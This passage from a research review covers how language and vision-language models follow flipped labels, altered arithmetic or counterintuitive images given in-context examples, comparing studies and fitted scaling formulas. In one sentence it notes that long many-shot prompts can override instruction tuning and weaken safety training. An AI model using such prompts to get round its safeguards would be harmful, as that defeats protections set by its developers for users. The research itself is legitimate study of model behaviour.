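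Examples in a prompt can also lead small models to answer against the familiar meaning of the label words. In Liu's test with eight identical wrong labels, accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six base models, which had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the middle layers still held the correct answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it. Repeating a single label is much easier than applying a flipped rule, so these results are not evidence that the models could learn such a rule.

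### Changing the model instead of the prompt

A model may fail to learn a flipped rule from a prompt because of the examples, its capacity or the way it learns from prompts. Fine-tuning on the same examples helps to separate these causes. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compared three methods on the puzzle with swapped "yes" and "no" labels described earlier, using Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. The first method gave the model the examples only in the prompt. Plain fine-tuning trained the model on each question and answer separately. The combined method trained the model on prompts containing several examples, then gave it examples again during testing.

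The combined method did even better than plain fine-tuning, which far outperformed prompting alone. With fewer than ten examples, plain fine-tuning seemed better than both alternatives, but only because its answers were closer to random. The other methods were already solving the puzzle correctly, which gives the wrong answer when the labels are swapped. A score below chance on a test with flipped labels can therefore come from a more capable model.

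The researchers also added an instruction that all answers were flipped. This clearly improved results for both kinds of fine-tuning, whereas the instructions used by Kossen and colleagues lost their effect as the number of examples grew. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned models were trained with the instruction and could learn to follow it. The models and tasks also differed.

Gemma 2 evidently could learn the swap, and the examples contained enough information to teach it, but the model lacked an effective way to learn the rule from the prompt. A second task in the same study, without flipped labels, shows how large the gap between learning from a prompt and learning from fine-tuning can be. The model had to track whether the number of 1s in a string of 20 digits was odd or even after each digit. With 300 examples in the prompt, it barely reached 2% accuracy. With plain fine-tuning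 it needed about 100 examples to reach 100%, and with the combined method about 30.

### Training a model to take labels as arbitrary

Fine-tuning a model on a flipped task teaches it that one task. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe a more general method, symbol tuning, which trains a model to rely on whatever labels a prompt uses. They took 22 language datasets, removed the instructions, and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. Each training prompt contained two to ten examples per class. Because labels like "foo" or "7431" don't reveal the task, the model has to learn from the examples which inputs go with which label.

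The researchers started from Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, in sizes from 8 to 540 billion parameters. They tested the models on six two-class datasets not used in training, with four examples per class and all labels flipped. As in Kossen and colleagues' experiments, the flipped answer counted as correct. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below 50% because they kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy by 26.5 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion-parameter model and 34.0 in the largest, although the training included no flipped labels.

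These gains overstate how well the models learned the flipped labels, because average accuracy ended up around 50%, which a model can reach by giving up the labels' ordinary meaning without learning the flipped one. The 8-billion-parameter model also became about seven points worse on prompts with ordinary labels, so some of its gain may come from damage to its prior knowledge. However, the larger models became slightly better on those prompts, and on three of the six datasets the symbol-tuned models followed the flipped labels well above chance.

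Overall, symbol tuning restored the models' ability to follow flipped labels to about the level of the original PaLM models, or slightly above it. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* had found that instruction tuning lowered this ability. A plausible reason is that the instructions and meaningful labels in instruction tuning usually reveal the task, so a model can do well while ignoring the examples, whereas symbol tuning rewards using them. When Wei, Hou and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training data, a larger share of symbol-tuning data led to better performance on flipped labels, while about 16% was enough for most of the gain on other prompts.

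Results from other studies show the same effect of instruction tuning. On all five of Kossen and colleagues' single-text tasks, flipped labels lowered accuracy more in the instruction-tuned version of Falcon's 7-billion-parameter model than in the base version. The same was true of the 40-billion-parameter model on four of the five tasks, and on hate speech the loss rose from 20 points in the base version to 53 in the tuned one. In *Semantic Anchors*, the base version of Llama 3.1 was less accurate than the instruction-tuned version on six of eight tasks after eight inverted examples, which suggests that the base version followed those examples more.

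Newer research on factual statements has found a similar pattern. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) gave models a short statement that contradicted a fact they knew. In all three model families it tested, instruction-tuned versions accepted the false statement less often than base versions. When a believable passage supported the same false claim, both versions accepted it 88 to 100% of the time. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) likewise found that base models were generally as easy to sway as instruction-tuned ones or easier, though Qwen3-8B was an exception. Accepting a false statement is different from following flipped labels, but these results make it less likely that the effect was peculiar to PaLM.

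How strongly a model resists flipped labels depends on its training and is not a fixed property of in-context learning. Pretraining may create the preference for the labels' ordinary meanings, but later training can strengthen or weaken it. A plateau measured in one model may not appear in a model trained differently.

### What a plateau could mean

A flat curve has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different results for longer prompts. There may be a fixed limit on how much examples can change the model's answers. The model may still be learning, but so slowly that the prompt ends before it has learned the flipped rule. Or the model may be too small to learn it from a prompt of any length.

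A fixed limit and slow learning can look nearly the same within a short window. Two hypothetical learners show this, both starting with a preference for ordinary labels, as the ratio-matching learner can. The slow learner starts as if it had seen 20 ordinary examples and counts every flipped example in full. The limited learner starts as if it had seen only three, but counts each flipped example 5% less than the one after it. The table shows the probability that each gives the flipped label.

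| Flipped demonstrations | 20 | 70 | 140 | 280 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 50% | 78% | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| Limited learner | 81% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

A learner with a fixed limit and a slow learner differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point at 140 examples, the most that Kossen and colleagues could fit into a prompt. The slow learner gains only about four points between 100 and 140 examples, which is roughly the random error in an accuracy based on 100 runs. The difference between the learners is easy to see at 1,000 examples. Doubling the prompt again should leave even the label probabilities unchanged if there is a fixed limit. If learning is slow, the probability of the flipped label should keep rising, though by less with each added example.

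The evidence for slow learning is strongest where accuracy with reversed labels nearly matched accuracy with the original ones. Llama 2 70B lost at most two points on film reviews, hate speech and subjective sentences, so no fixed limit kept its answers from following the reversed labels on those tasks, though one might still have limited its confidence. The rising curves in *Semantic Anchors* also fit slow learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports that a model needed substantially more examples to follow flipped labels in financial news than to take on a persona.

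The theory's single-rule learner fits the reported plateaus less well. If it learns very little from each example, its curve should be steepest near the crossover point and then rise to the same level as with ordinary labels, rather than settle at a lower level of confidence. Slow learning can explain a flat stretch only if each example adds less than the one before, or if the model averages the two rules instead of choosing between them.

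If a model is too small to follow reversed labels, longer prompts should make no difference, but a larger model given the same prompt should do better. With the same number of film review examples, reversing the labels lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 34 points at 7 billion parameters, 14 at 13 billion and 2 at 70 billion. Gao and Gao also found that, in one model family ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, larger models followed reversed labels more often. As this tendency increased, so did the influence on word meaning of the attention heads that work against the most recent label.

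Model size does not fully explain these results. On news topics, the largest Llama 2 lost 51 points, slightly more than the smallest, and in *Semantic Anchors* the 4-billion-parameter Gemma followed flipped film-review labels less than the 1-billion one. Before attributing a failure to a model's size, an experimenter should also check that the model can learn the task with arbitrary labels, such as A and B. If it learns those but not the flipped words, it can tell the classes apart and learn new labels for them, so it must be failing because the flipped labels conflict with the words' usual meanings.

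The short prompt plausibly explains why the largest Llama 2 resisted rotated labels on news topics, since it had only about 11 examples for each of the four labels. But results from such a short prompt cannot rule out a fixed limit that more examples would not overcome. Giving one model several hundred examples, and recording the probability of the flipped label each time the number of examples doubles, would distinguish between the two explanations.

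## Many-shot experiments and the curves fitted to them

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues claimed that many-shot prompts can override pretraining biases that few-shot prompts do not. If they are right, the plateau that Kossen and colleagues found with flipped labels may only mean that the prompts were too short. Zou, Khalifa and Wang note in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) that Agarwal and colleagues tested only one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that extra demonstrations generally improved its performance. Other researchers have since tested many-shot prompts on different models, and some have tried to predict how many demonstrations a model needs before it changes its answer.

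### A formula for the crossover point

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave models between zero and 128 demonstrations and measured the probability the models gave to the answer the demonstrations supported. They used 25 prompt lengths and averaged the results for each setting over 100 random sequences of demonstrations. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Others used Qwen2.5 (7 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All four models were instruction-tuned.

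In most of the experiments, the demonstrations taught a persona. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the demonstrations gave the "yes" or "no" answers of someone with a certain trait. One persona believed that life has no meaning, a view that instruction tuning discourages. Others had an interest in science or music, which the models already tended to express. The matching answer was "yes" for half the statements, so always answering "yes" would match the persona only half the time. Another experiment used a flipped-label task from Agarwal and colleagues. It took sentences from financial news and rotated the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so that each word had a new meaning.

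Bigelow and colleagues describe all these results with one formula for the log odds of the new rule:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + g\,N^{1-a}$$

Here p is the probability that the model follows the new rule after N demonstrations. The logarithm of the prior odds is b, which is negative when the model favours its default. The strength of the evidence is g, and a sets how quickly the evidence from each further example shrinks. If a is 0, every example adds the same amount, as it does for the ideal learner in the theory section. If a is between 0 and 1, the total evidence keeps growing, but each example adds less than the one before.

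The exponent comes from earlier findings that a model's predictions improve with the length of a text roughly as a power law. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the evidence from the nth example shrinks in the same way, in proportion to n⁻ᵃ. Adding up the examples then gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-a} \approx \frac{A}{1-a}\,N^{1-a}$$

where A is the size of the first contribution, so g equals A/(1 − a). The model reaches the crossover point when the log odds are zero:

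$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{-b}{g}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

Suppose g = 1 and a = 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. A model with b = −6 starts with odds of about 400 to 1 against the new rule and reaches even odds after 36 examples. A model with b = −12 starts with odds of about 163,000 to 1 against it and needs 144 examples to reach even odds. The table shows the probability that each model follows the new rule.

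| Demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 144 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −6 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| b = −12 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 98% |

Up to 36 examples appear to have no effect on the second model, but 256 convert it almost completely. Many-shot prompts could therefore succeed where few-shot prompts fail even if the model learns from both in the same way.

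The formula also makes the prior matter much more than it does for an ideal learner. For an ideal learner, squaring the prior odds only doubles the number of examples needed, as the theory section showed. The next table shows how the effect of squaring the odds changes with a when g is 1.

| a | Examples needed, b = −6 | Examples needed, b = −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 144 |
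| 0.75 | 1,296 | 20,736 |

An ideal learner that expects one label in ten to be wrong multiplies its odds by 9 with each example, so 100 examples multiply them by 9¹⁰⁰. If the first example has the same effect but the log odds grow with the square root of the number of examples, 100 examples multiply the odds by only 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A default that takes 100 examples to overcome is then no longer absurdly strong.

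Examples can diminish in value without producing a plateau. The learner in the previous section that counted each example 5% less than the next could never gather more evidence than 20 full examples provide. Under the power law, the total evidence has no upper limit as long as a is below 1, so enough examples will eventually override any default. But this is an assumption of the formula. Bigelow and colleagues also fix the highest possible probability at 100%, so their curve can't level off at a lower value.

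### How well the formula fits

The researchers fitted the four parameters of their full model to 725 averages for each task and language model, one for each combination of the 25 prompt lengths and 29 strengths of activation steering. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations, which the formula treats as a change to b. The researchers then compared predictions with results left out of the fit. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation averaged 0.98 over the five main personas and was 0.96 for flipped labels. It was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the model already leaned towards. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

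These correlations, though impressive, are weak evidence about longer prompts, because the researchers left some steering strengths out of the fit but no prompt lengths. When the formula predicted a result at 128 examples, it had already been fitted to results at that length from other steering strengths. A harder test would fit the formula to prompts of up to 32 examples and predict the results for longer ones. The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected models to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, so their results can't show how often a model still follows its default after that many.

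The formula fits averages better than individual runs. An average can rise smoothly even if each run switches abruptly, as long as the runs switch at different points. The fitted curve therefore gives the typical crossover but may reveal little about how gradually any single prompt changes a model's answers.

Either a lower b or a smaller g could explain why flipped labels needed substantially more demonstrations than personas. As in the theory section, answer probabilities well before the crossover could distinguish these explanations, but they are harder to interpret here because there are three labels. A model that stopped using the labels' ordinary meanings and guessed at random would give the flipped label a probability of 33% without having learned the rotation.

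The 70-billion-parameter Llama took on personas after only a few examples, in many cases much sooner than the smaller models did. This fits the earlier results, where small models barely reacted to reversed labels, although Bigelow and colleagues report results for the larger model only on personas.

Newer models also give past evidence less than its full weight. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a record of coin flips, then added sixteen new flips and measured how far each model's prediction moved. From this they calculated how many new flips the old record was worth. For an ideal learner, 64 old flips are worth 64 new ones. For the nine models, they were worth between 20 and 53, and the largest model came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote down the number of heads and tails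 in a reasoning step, the same 64 flips were worth 58 to 67.

Li and colleagues measured the weight of old flips relative to new ones, which isn't quite the same as the declining value of each extra example in the power law, but their result suggests that much of that decline is avoidable. A model that tallies its examples before answering might cross over much earlier than one that answers at once. A formula fitted to a model that answers at once would then overestimate how many examples the tallying model needs. Li and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on treating steering as a change to b. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen flips undid the effect of a steering vector, but a neutral passage of the same length did not.

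### The Bayesian scaling law

The formula that Arora and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule (see the theory section) instead uses the same efficiency coefficient K for every example, so the hundredth example counts as much as the first. Doubling the log prior odds therefore doubles the crossover point, whatever the value of K. The fit can set the formula's highest probability, P⁺, below 100%, so the formula can describe a curve that levels off early.

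Arora and colleagues first tested the law on artificial text, where they knew the correct prior. The training text came in equal parts from five hidden Markov models, simple random generators that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models with one to 16 layers, gave each a prompt of examples from one generator, and recorded the probability of the correct next symbol as the examples accumulated. Models with fewer than three layers did not learn from the examples. In the others, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been, and K generally rose with the length of each example.

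They compared the law with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability, first for curves fitted to all the data and then for curves fitted to the first 5% of points and tested on the rest.

| Curve | Error when fitted to all points | Error when predicting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 |
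| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |

All four curves fit the complete data about equally well, but the Bayesian law best predicted the later part of the data, with an error about a fifth lower than the power law's. The logistic curve fit the complete data best by a small margin but was much worse at prediction, which shows why a close fit is weak evidence for any account of how models learn. Bigelow and colleagues' formula has not yet been tested on how well it predicts later data.

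The advantage is less clear in real language models. Arora and colleagues fitted the same curves to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions, personas and other behaviours. Average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 0.163, and most differences were not statistically significant. Many of the models also got worse near the end of their context windows, so the researchers used only the first 90% of each window. None of the four curves is meant to describe a decline, and leaving out the end of the window hides some of the cases where extra examples do harm.

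The law is more useful for studying what further training changes. Arora and colleagues trained their small models again on text from just one of the five generators. After enough of this training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that generator, though larger models needed more training for this to happen. Modest amounts changed the prior strongly but had little effect on the probabilities that the law uses to represent a model's knowledge of each generator. The models could therefore still recognise the other four generators, but needed more examples to do so. A second method, training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed both the prior and these probabilities, and made all the curves fit less well.

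The researchers found the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Instruction tuning lowered the prior on the behaviours it discouraged, but with enough examples the fitted probability of the corresponding task still rose to its maximum. Long prompts can therefore weaken a model's safety training. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, this kind of tuning lowers b and does not change g. In the worked case, lowering b from −6 to −12 delays the switch from 36 examples to 144 but does not prevent it.

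If this is right, instruction-tuned models should resist flipped labels more than base models in short prompts and about equally in long ones. The studies described earlier found the difference in short prompts, but they didn't use prompts long enough to test whether it disappears. The conclusion also assumes that the fitted prior is meaningful, which Arora and colleagues could check only on artificial text. For Llama, curves without a prior fit equally well.

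### Whether long prompts catch up with the default

An experiment has to compare the new rule with the default at the same prompt length to show that many-shot prompts completely overcome a pretraining bias. Bigelow and colleagues don't report this comparison for the financial news labels, but *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) reports one for altered labels on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy with the altered labels was near chance with few examples and quickly rose above 80% as more were added. With many examples, it matched accuracy with ordinary labels on film-review sentiment and news topics.

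The altered labels were probably closer to arbitrary symbols, which conflict with nothing the model has learned, than to reversed labels. A model that still trusts the ordinary meaning of reversed labels should start well below chance, but this one started near it. The result therefore may not contradict Kossen and colleagues, who found that the same model lost 51 points on news topics when they rotated the labels. It shows that a long prompt can teach a new set of labels completely, but not whether it can do so when those labels strongly conflict with what the model has learned.

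The number of classes also affects how many examples a prompt needs. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested several models on detecting illicit promotion online. On two-class tasks, the Mistral, Llama and Qwen models improved steadily up to 32 examples and then levelled off. With more classes, all the models were still improving at 128 examples. The labels were ordinary ones, so the levelling off on two-class tasks need not reflect resistance. The difference between two-class tasks and those with more classes supports the view that 45 demonstrations were too few to reveal a permanent limit in the experiment with rotated labels on four news topics.

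Altered arithmetic is a better test of strong defaults, because every model has been trained extensively on the normal rules. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of simple sums in nine ways. Under one rule, every answer is 5 too high, so 123 + 10 is 138. Under another, every number is read backwards, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1, and the answer, 322, is written as 223. The researchers told the model that mathematical notation had changed, but it had to infer the rule from the examples. The table shows the average accuracy over all nine rules.

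| Model | 0 examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 18.9% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% |

About a fifth of the questions have the same answer under the normal rule and the altered one, so a model that ignores the examples scores about 20%. Assuming the models get those questions right, GPT-5 follows the altered rule on about 84% of the remaining questions with 512 examples, and the largest Qwen model does so on about 39%. Both are below the near-perfect score expected on such easy sums.

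Hundreds of examples clearly helped, but not for the models that had failed to improve with a handful. GPT-5 made most of its gain with the first eight examples, and the smallest Qwen model in the table had gained nothing by the end. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano do better because they reason before the final answer and can work through an unfamiliar rule. That would agree with Li and colleagues' finding that writing down the counts restores the weight a model gives to past coin flips. However, GPT-5 is no longer current, and there seems to be no comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026.

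An average over nine rules can also create a plateau that no single rule has. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen did well on simple rules, such as adding a constant or changing the sign of the answer. When the rule swapped two digits or reversed their order, the model still often gave the normal answer after 512 examples. O'Brien and colleagues separated these reversions to standard arithmetic from new errors, which were wrong under both standard arithmetic and the new rule. On most tasks, extra examples made reversions rarer and new errors more common, because the model gave up standard arithmetic before it could apply the new rule.

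In any test of whether examples overcome a bias, accuracy on the new rule may level off because the model still follows its default or because the new rule is hard to apply, and only the wrong answers can show which. Flipping the labels on a two-class task makes the new rule as easy to apply as the old one, but a return to the default then looks the same as a random mistake. A third label or a "neither" option would help distinguish them.

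### Learning a rule or copying similar examples

A model could also follow flipped labels without learning that they are flipped. Suppose a prompt contains several hundred reviews and the new review complains about cold soup. Some of the earlier reviews probably complain about cold food too, all labelled "positive", and the model could copy that label. A short prompt is much less likely to contain such a close match.

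Work on ordinary labels suggests that models rely heavily on this kind of lookup. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) raised the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 and gained an average of 36.8 points on five classification tasks with a long-context version of Llama 2. They also limited the model's attention so that each example could draw only on nearby examples and a small block at the start of the prompt, while the test item could still draw on every example. On a task with 77 possible labels for bank customers' questions, blocks of 50 examples gave 95% of the performance of unrestricted attention.

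If the model had built one rule by comparing all the demonstrations, cutting the links between distant ones should have hurt performance much more. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because they are more likely to contain relevant examples. Their selection tests support this. Choosing the demonstrations most similar to each question beat a random choice by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500, presumably because a large random set already includes similar ones.

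Performance still depended on some comparison between neighbouring examples, and it fell almost to zero when blocks held fewer than ten examples. On a task with 151 labels, sorting a prompt of 1,169 examples by label, so that neighbours nearly always shared a label, lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. Ordinary shuffling had less effect in longer prompts, changing less than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with ten.

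Zou and colleagues tested the lookup idea by removing examples. For prompts of seven lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, they deleted either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the test item or the 10% least similar, and calculated

$$\text{sample learning ratio} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l}\frac{\text{score without the least similar}}{\text{score without the most similar}}$$

The sum runs over the seven lengths l. If a model at one length scores 80% without the dissimilar examples and 64% without the similar ones, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio near 1 means that similar examples are no more useful than dissimilar ones. Classification tasks had clearly higher ratios than mathematics or summarisation, where the ratio was close to 1. The pattern held when the researchers replaced similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so the loss of labels from the prompt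 was not the only cause.

Most of these tasks have dozens of labels, and a model can hardly choose the right one without seeing a similar case. Copying may matter less for sentiment, which has only two or three labels. In the experiment by Kossen and colleagues with ten film reviews, the model did not always give the flipped label even when the prompt included an exact copy of the test review with that label. Still, a high score with a long flipped-label prompt is ambiguous until someone checks which examples it depends on. This could be checked by flipping the labels on hundreds of film reviews and then testing the model on restaurant reviews. A model that has learned the reversal should apply it to both kinds of review, while one that copies from close matches should do worse on the restaurant reviews.

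Copying could also explain the power law. As a random set of demonstrations grows, the best match for a new question keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The curve would therefore flatten as it rises, much as it does for a model that updates a belief about a rule and discounts part of the evidence. A good fit to Bigelow and colleagues' formula can't show whether a model is copying or updating a belief.

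*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) studies this question in a cleaner setting, using random walks on a hidden graph. The points of the graph are familiar words, and the prompt lists them in the order a random walk visits them, so each word is followed only by one of its neighbours. As the prompt grew, the model's internal representations of the words suddenly rearranged to match the graph. With words that already have a strong order, such as the days of the week, the new arrangement appeared but did not displace the old one. More context therefore doesn't always remove a structure learned in pretraining, at least in the model's internal representations.

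Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on two such graphs, a ring and a four-by-four grid, in set proportions. They used the base version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and extended Bigelow and colleagues' formula in three ways. The fit could choose the highest accuracy, so the curve no longer had to reach 100%. The value of b became lower for graphs that take longer to describe, at 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring. For each graph, N became the part of the prompt that came from that graph:

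$$b = b_0 - \lambda C, \qquad N_{\text{effective}} = \rho N$$

C is the length of the description, λ is the penalty for each bit, and ρ is the graph's mixing ratio. A graph that needs 36 units of its own text needs a 72-unit prompt at a ratio of 50% and a 144-unit prompt at 25%. Text from the rival graph lengthens the prompt but doesn't count as evidence against the first graph, unlike a contrary label in the theory section.

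The fitted penalty was positive, so the model seemed to start out more biased against the more complex grid. It also switched to the grid later when the prompt had a larger share of ring text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take both results as evidence that the model infers a structure, because simple copying should treat all graphs alike. The later switch is weak evidence, since a prompt with less grid text also gives a copying model fewer grid transitions to copy. The penalty comes from only two graphs, and random walks on a ring and a grid also differ in how often they return to the same words.

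The evidence from inside the model is more informative. When a prompt mixed walks from the two graphs evenly, the researchers found both graphs in the model at once, in separate sets of directions, whereas copying recent transitions should have produced a single blend. They also transplanted activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. In the late layers, this raised the model's preference for grid neighbours, including pairs that never appeared in the ring prompt. However, those pairs may well have appeared in the grid prompt, so the transplant could have carried copied information. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and structural inference operate in parallel, which also seems the safest reading of the many-shot results.

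### When added examples do harm

All the formulas so far describe learning that continues or levels off, but accuracy sometimes falls as a prompt grows. *AdapShot* (2026) reports declines in two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models at several hundred examples. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compares short and long prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the model family that Agarwal and colleagues used. The table shows some results from these two papers alongside one from O'Brien and colleagues.

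| Model and task | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, science questions | 76% with 256 examples | 73% with 512 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, competition mathematics | 86.3% with 8 | 82.3% with 400 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, school mathematics | 94.5% with 8 | 95.1% with 400 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, graduate-level science | 57.1% with 8 | 56.7% with 250 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, altered arithmetic | 19.4% with 64 | 16.9% with 512 |

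Several of these differences are small, and two are under one point, but other papers report changes in the same direction. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that performance on algebra tasks levelled off at around ten examples and mostly declined beyond 50. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose and then fell in every model tested, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. A 14-billion-parameter model declined less than a 7-billion-parameter one.

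In most of these tasks, the examples don't conflict with the model's default. Gemini could already solve competition mathematics, so it had little to learn from 400 worked solutions, which also made the prompt much longer. The cheat-sheet study also found more answers in the wrong format with long prompts, which lowers accuracy even if the model follows the same rule. It recommends reserving many-shot prompts for specific tasks that the model doesn't already do well.

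Bertsch and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no harm from longer prompts in classification. They allowed only valid labels as answers, which excludes format errors, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With those two models, accuracy levelled off fairly early while the number of invalid labels continued to fall. Zou and colleagues found more decline. On tasks where similar examples help most, some models got worse beyond 32,000 tokens, and on the other tasks all the models did. However, when a dataset ran out of examples, they repeated some to fill the prompt, so part of the added text contained nothing new.

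Experiments with altered arithmetic show that adding examples can also hurt a model that is learning a new rule. Llama 3 8B reached 32.7% accuracy with 64 examples, but its accuracy fell sharply after 128. In Qwen2.5 7B, answers that followed ordinary arithmetic became rarer at first, then returned as the prompt grew. A longer prompt can therefore bring back a default that a shorter one had partly suppressed. An experimenter who compared only the shortest and longest prompts would miss the peak and underestimate what the examples can do.

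*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) lists length, noise and the dilution of informative examples as likely causes of harm. These are hard to separate by adding examples, because that changes both the length and the content. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the total at 32 demonstrations and editing between 25% and 100% of them. They turned sentences such as "I can say that this film is wonderful" into "I can't say that this film is wonderful" and changed the label to match, so every label was still correct. They also instructed the models to judge sentiment.

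The edited examples lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences in every model family tested, including the recent Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, sometimes below what the model achieved with no examples. The drop was largest in smaller models and generally grew with the share of edited examples. For comparison, the researchers replaced demonstrations with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. From this and other checks, they concluded that the edits did more than distract the models from the task.

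Their explanation is that many negated sentences make reversal look like part of the rule. For a model that reacts mainly to the word "wonderful", the edited example pairs a positive word with the label "negative", just as a flipped label would. All 32 examples are labelled by ordinary sentiment, but the model may treat them as a mixture of two rules. Adding more examples of the same kind can then strengthen the wrong rule, even though every label is correct.

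## Experiments with images that contradict what a model expects

A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) often answers "2" when shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs it has. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues at Princeton University (October 2026) used pictures like this to test whether demonstrations can make a model answer from the image instead of from what it learned in training.

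When asked how many legs a peacock in a picture has, a model can count them or recall that birds have two. A picture of an ordinary peacock is an ambiguous example because both methods give the same answer, while a picture of a three-legged peacock is disambiguating because the answers differ. Even recent models strongly tend to rely on recall. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In about three-quarters of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number for that animal or object.

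### The Princeton experiment

Wang, Wu and colleagues set five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. They used 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, such as a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Google's Gemini produced both kinds, so a model could not tell them apart by signs of editing. Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the picture only if both chose that answer.

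Prompts contained between 0 and 32 demonstrations, each with a picture, a question and an answer. For each task and prompt length, the researchers drew ten sets of demonstrations and used them for all the test pictures. Each set had equal numbers of every answer where possible, and about as many altered pictures as ordinary ones. A prompt with 16 demonstrations therefore had about eight disambiguating examples, as in Si and colleagues' experiment on reviews.

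With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The table gives the reported changes by task, in percentage points.

| Task | Altered, 8B | Altered, 32B | Altered, 235B | Ordinary, 8B | Ordinary, 32B | Ordinary, 235B |
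|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg count | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 | 0 | −7.0 | −6.3 |
| Animal colour | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 | +3.3 | −3.8 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 | +7.5 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Object direction | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 | +7.8 | −0.2 | +2.9 |

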